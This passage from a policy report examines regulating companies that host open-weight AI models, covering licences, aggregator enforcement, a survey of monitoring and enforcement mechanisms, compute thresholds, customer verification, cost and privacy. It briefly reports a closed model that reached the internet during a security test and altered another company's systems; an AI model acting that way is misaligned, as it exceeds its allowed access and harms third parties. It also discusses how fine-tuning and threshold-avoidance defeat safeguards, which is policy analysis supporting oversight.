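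Neither account mentions a duty for companies that host someone else's model. Both bills could still affect hosts indirectly, depending on whom a refusal or an emergency order binds. If the government refused to approve a Chinese model whose weights were already online, the refusal would make little difference unless it also stopped American companies from serving it.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision suits accidents, such as an agent unintentionally breaking into a company, better than misuse such as fraud, where the model does what its user asked. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, which is longer than the best open-weight models have recently needed to catch up with closed ones.

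### Rules that hosts and developers set themselves

Where the law imposes no duties on a host, the only rules are those in licences, contracts and the host's own policies. A developer's licence can forbid harmful uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms are easy to enforce, and cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. A licence is more useful against a host than against an anonymous downloader, because the host is a known company with something to lose. But many developers choose permissive licences. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which sets no conditions on how a host screens its customers.

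Aggregators can hold hosts to stricter rules than the law does, because hosts lose business if they lose an aggregator's traffic. OpenRouter removed three hosts after the Dragos findings without waiting for a regulator to act. Download sites also have content policies, but Hugging Face enforces its policy unevenly against altered models.

In April 2024, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, held a workshop with GitHub on who should prevent misuse of open models. The resulting *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* says that people often overlook hosting services. A host that runs a model on its own platform may be able to monitor how the model is used, much as an app maker can. The document also warns that when many companies are involved, it can happen that none of them takes responsibility. Its recommendations, which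 include clear moderation rules for hosted models, are voluntary.

### What a law on serving could require

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty mechanisms regulators could use if they governed the use of models as well as their training, and rates how close each is to working. Fifteen already have commercial technology in production at a major provider.

| Kind of mechanism | Number | In production | Examples in production |
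|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | 4 | Counting tokens, identifying the account behind a request |
| Verification | 7 | 4 | Signing records of an agent's actions, reporting test results |
| Enforcement | 7 | 7 | Output filters, rate limits, switching off a deployment |

Ansari expects two of the other five to be ready within about two or three years: logs of which experts a mixture-of-experts model activates, and proof that a model ran in a trusted execution environment. Mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer and hardware certificates for each answer need five to ten years of research. Ansari rates energy monitoring for individual requests as speculative.

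The ratings are based mostly on product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a briefer look at Amazon's Bedrock service, so they describe large providers rather than a typical small host. They can also lag behind what specialist companies offer. Ansari considers one kind of confidential inference a few years off because none of the four large providers offers it through its API, but Phala and NEAR AI already sell it. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

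"In production" means only that the technology exists. Ansari tested each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles (the model's developer, the company serving it, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it). Output filtering was adequate against two of the twelve, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. Identifying accounts was adequate against two, partly effective against two and inadequate against two, and did not apply to the other six.

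The listed mechanisms work only when the host cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. None was adequate against a highly capable state that served the model itself. Fine-tuning also defeats safeguards inside the model, but controls that the host applies from outside can still work afterward.

This limits what a law could achieve, but it doesn't make one useless. The most likely new entrants are people who can't run a large model themselves, and they mostly belong to the groups against which Ansari finds the mechanisms effective. The mechanisms also need the host's cooperation, which is harder to secure. A law can make a reluctant host install a filter, but an inspector would have to check whether it is switched on, and a host that profits from being lax has a reason to set the filter's threshold high. Identity checks and rate limits still work when a host sells access to an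 altered model, but only if the host wants them to work or a regulator makes it use them.

#### Why training thresholds miss serving

Ansari also surveys three sets of rules based on the computing power used in training: the EU's, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations; the revoked American order's, with a threshold of 10²⁶; and the UK's emerging voluntary code. None of those thresholds places a duty on serving. The developer of a model above the threshold has the same duties however many people use it.

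Some powerful open-weight models may not reach the higher threshold at all. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token of text, so for a model like Kimi K3, with 104 billion active weights, the amount of text needed to reach a threshold C is

tokens = C ÷ (6 × 104 billion)

That gives about 16 trillion tokens for the European threshold and 160 trillion for the American one. Ansari describes other ways to stay below a threshold, such as building on an existing model or having a smaller one use more computing power on each answer. In an example from the paper, an ability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model compensates with more computation while answering. A host's processors then supply part of the ability, and no threshold in the survey counts the computation they do.

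### Checking who the customers are

One proposal would require companies that sell computing power to verify customers developing advanced AI, as banks have to verify theirs to prevent money laundering. Ansari traces it to Egan and Heim, who argued that the US government should impose the requirement. Heim and co-authors later proposed four roles for these companies: securing their facilities, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules.

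The proposal was about training, where a few large customers sign up for long jobs. Ansari thinks the same companies could check the customers of endpoints, but points out that they would have to handle a great many small requests, many of them sent by programs. They would also need a much lower threshold, because one set at the computing power of a large training run would miss practically everyone who misuses an endpoint. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, so 100 million tokens from Kimi K3, enough for a long search for software flaws, take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A customer would have to repeat that job some 480,000 times to reach 10²⁵.

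Checking every account would catch more misuse but would burden many honest people. A law could exempt accounts that use, say, no more than a million tokens a month. That would spare students and casual users, but it would also exempt the scammer from the earlier example, whose 2,000 emails take exactly a million tokens. The exemption makes more sense for weak models, which people can run at home anyway, than for the strongest ones. Aggregators would need separate rules, because the host may see only the aggregator's account and so can't verify the people using it.

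#### Can users simply go elsewhere?

One objection to requiring identification is that people who don't want to show it will use another host or their own machine. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that governing AI through a few suppliers of computing power is partly obsolete because people can run capable open-weight models in so many places. Ansari also cites Gomes, who concludes that restricting open-weight models without controlling hardware merely moves the risk.

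MacCarthy replies that moving is difficult. People still need to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. MacCarthy argues that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where they would be less attractive to ordinary users, and compares it with laws on guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people evade them.

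The comparison with guns is imperfect, because copying a file is free and leaves the original in place. The reply also doesn't apply to people who already have the weights and their own hardware. It is much stronger for a model the size of Kimi K3 than for one that fits on a laptop, for which checking customers achieves almost nothing. Someone who leaves a large model's endpoint to avoid an identity check has to rent a server. If cloud companies check those customers too, that person has to buy the hardware, find a foreign supplier or break into somebody else's account, as UNC6508 apparently did.

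The rule could still reduce harm if some blocked users moved to other hosts, as the invented example of 60 new entrants and 40 switchers illustrates. In the worst case, every blocked switcher goes back to a private copy. Even then, raising the share of harm that hosts stop from 30% to 80% would cut the harm that hosting adds from 42 units to 12, because blocked entrants have no private copy to go back to. If half of the 48 blocked entrants found a foreign host that stopped only 30%, they would do about 17 units of harm there, bringing the total to 29 and cancelling more than half of the rule's benefit. If enough people moved to a host that stopped nothing, the rule would achieve little.

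MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities and companies are the real difficulty, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks. The United States could also make compliance a condition of selling in its market. This condition would influence a foreign host with American business customers more than one that takes cryptocurrency from anonymous customers.

### Should hosts of open models meet the standards of closed services?

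The case for holding hosts of open-weight models to the same standards as closed developers is that their services can do the same harm. If both kinds of model can write a working exploit, the victim is harmed equally whether or not the attacker could also have downloaded the weights. The host can filter prompts and close accounts just as the closed developer can. If only the closed developer does so, it loses customers to hosts that don't, and misusers are among those with the most reason to switch.

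MacCarthy also argues that Meta should test Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights it plans to release, as rigorously as a closed model. The closed version 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. He answers the objection that anyone can strip the safeguards from open weights by pointing out that people can also get around those of closed models, and that this is no reason to leave them out. Ordinary customers of an endpoint use the model as the host provides it, so they benefit from its safeguards even if an attacker elsewhere has removed them from their own copy.

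In the United States, however, most safeguards on closed services are also voluntary. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Anthropic asks for identity documents in some circumstances, according to Ansari, but no general federal law on AI requires either. Requiring hosts of open models to do the same would mean either creating new legal duties for all providers or holding small hosts to rules that large developers chose for themselves.

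#### Cost

Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on how many customers a host has. If filters, reviewers and legal advice cost $600,000 a year, a host with Phala's former traffic from OpenRouter, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, would spend two to four cents per million tokens on them. A host with a hundredth of that traffic would have to charge two to four dollars more per million tokens to cover them, more than DeepSeek v3's whole output price in early 2025. Strict rules could therefore leave only a few large companies serving these models.

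American laws usually protect small firms by exempting them, as the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds would. If small hosts were exempt, misusers would move to them, and even one small host can serve many misusers. Basing the exemption on the model's capabilities instead would avoid this problem. A small company could serve a laptop-sized model with few requirements, but would need proper controls to serve one like GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Shared filters or screening by an aggregator could lower the cost for hosts that can't afford their own controls.

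#### Privacy and unmonitored copies

Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. In Europe, data protection law already limits how long a company may keep personal information and for what purpose. Requiring hosts to keep only flagged prompts would intrude less than requiring them to keep everything, and would reduce the amount of data that could be stolen.

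Equal standards may also push people towards copies that nobody monitors. Honest users may leave too, including the security staff whose evidence commercial filters blocked and companies that won't let a stranger read their documents. Their leaving does no harm by itself, but it expands the market for private machines and unfiltered hosts, which misusers can also use. Even if a strict rule works well in its first year, it could increase the number of misusers running their own copies in later years if it leads enough companies to pay for easy self-hosting software.
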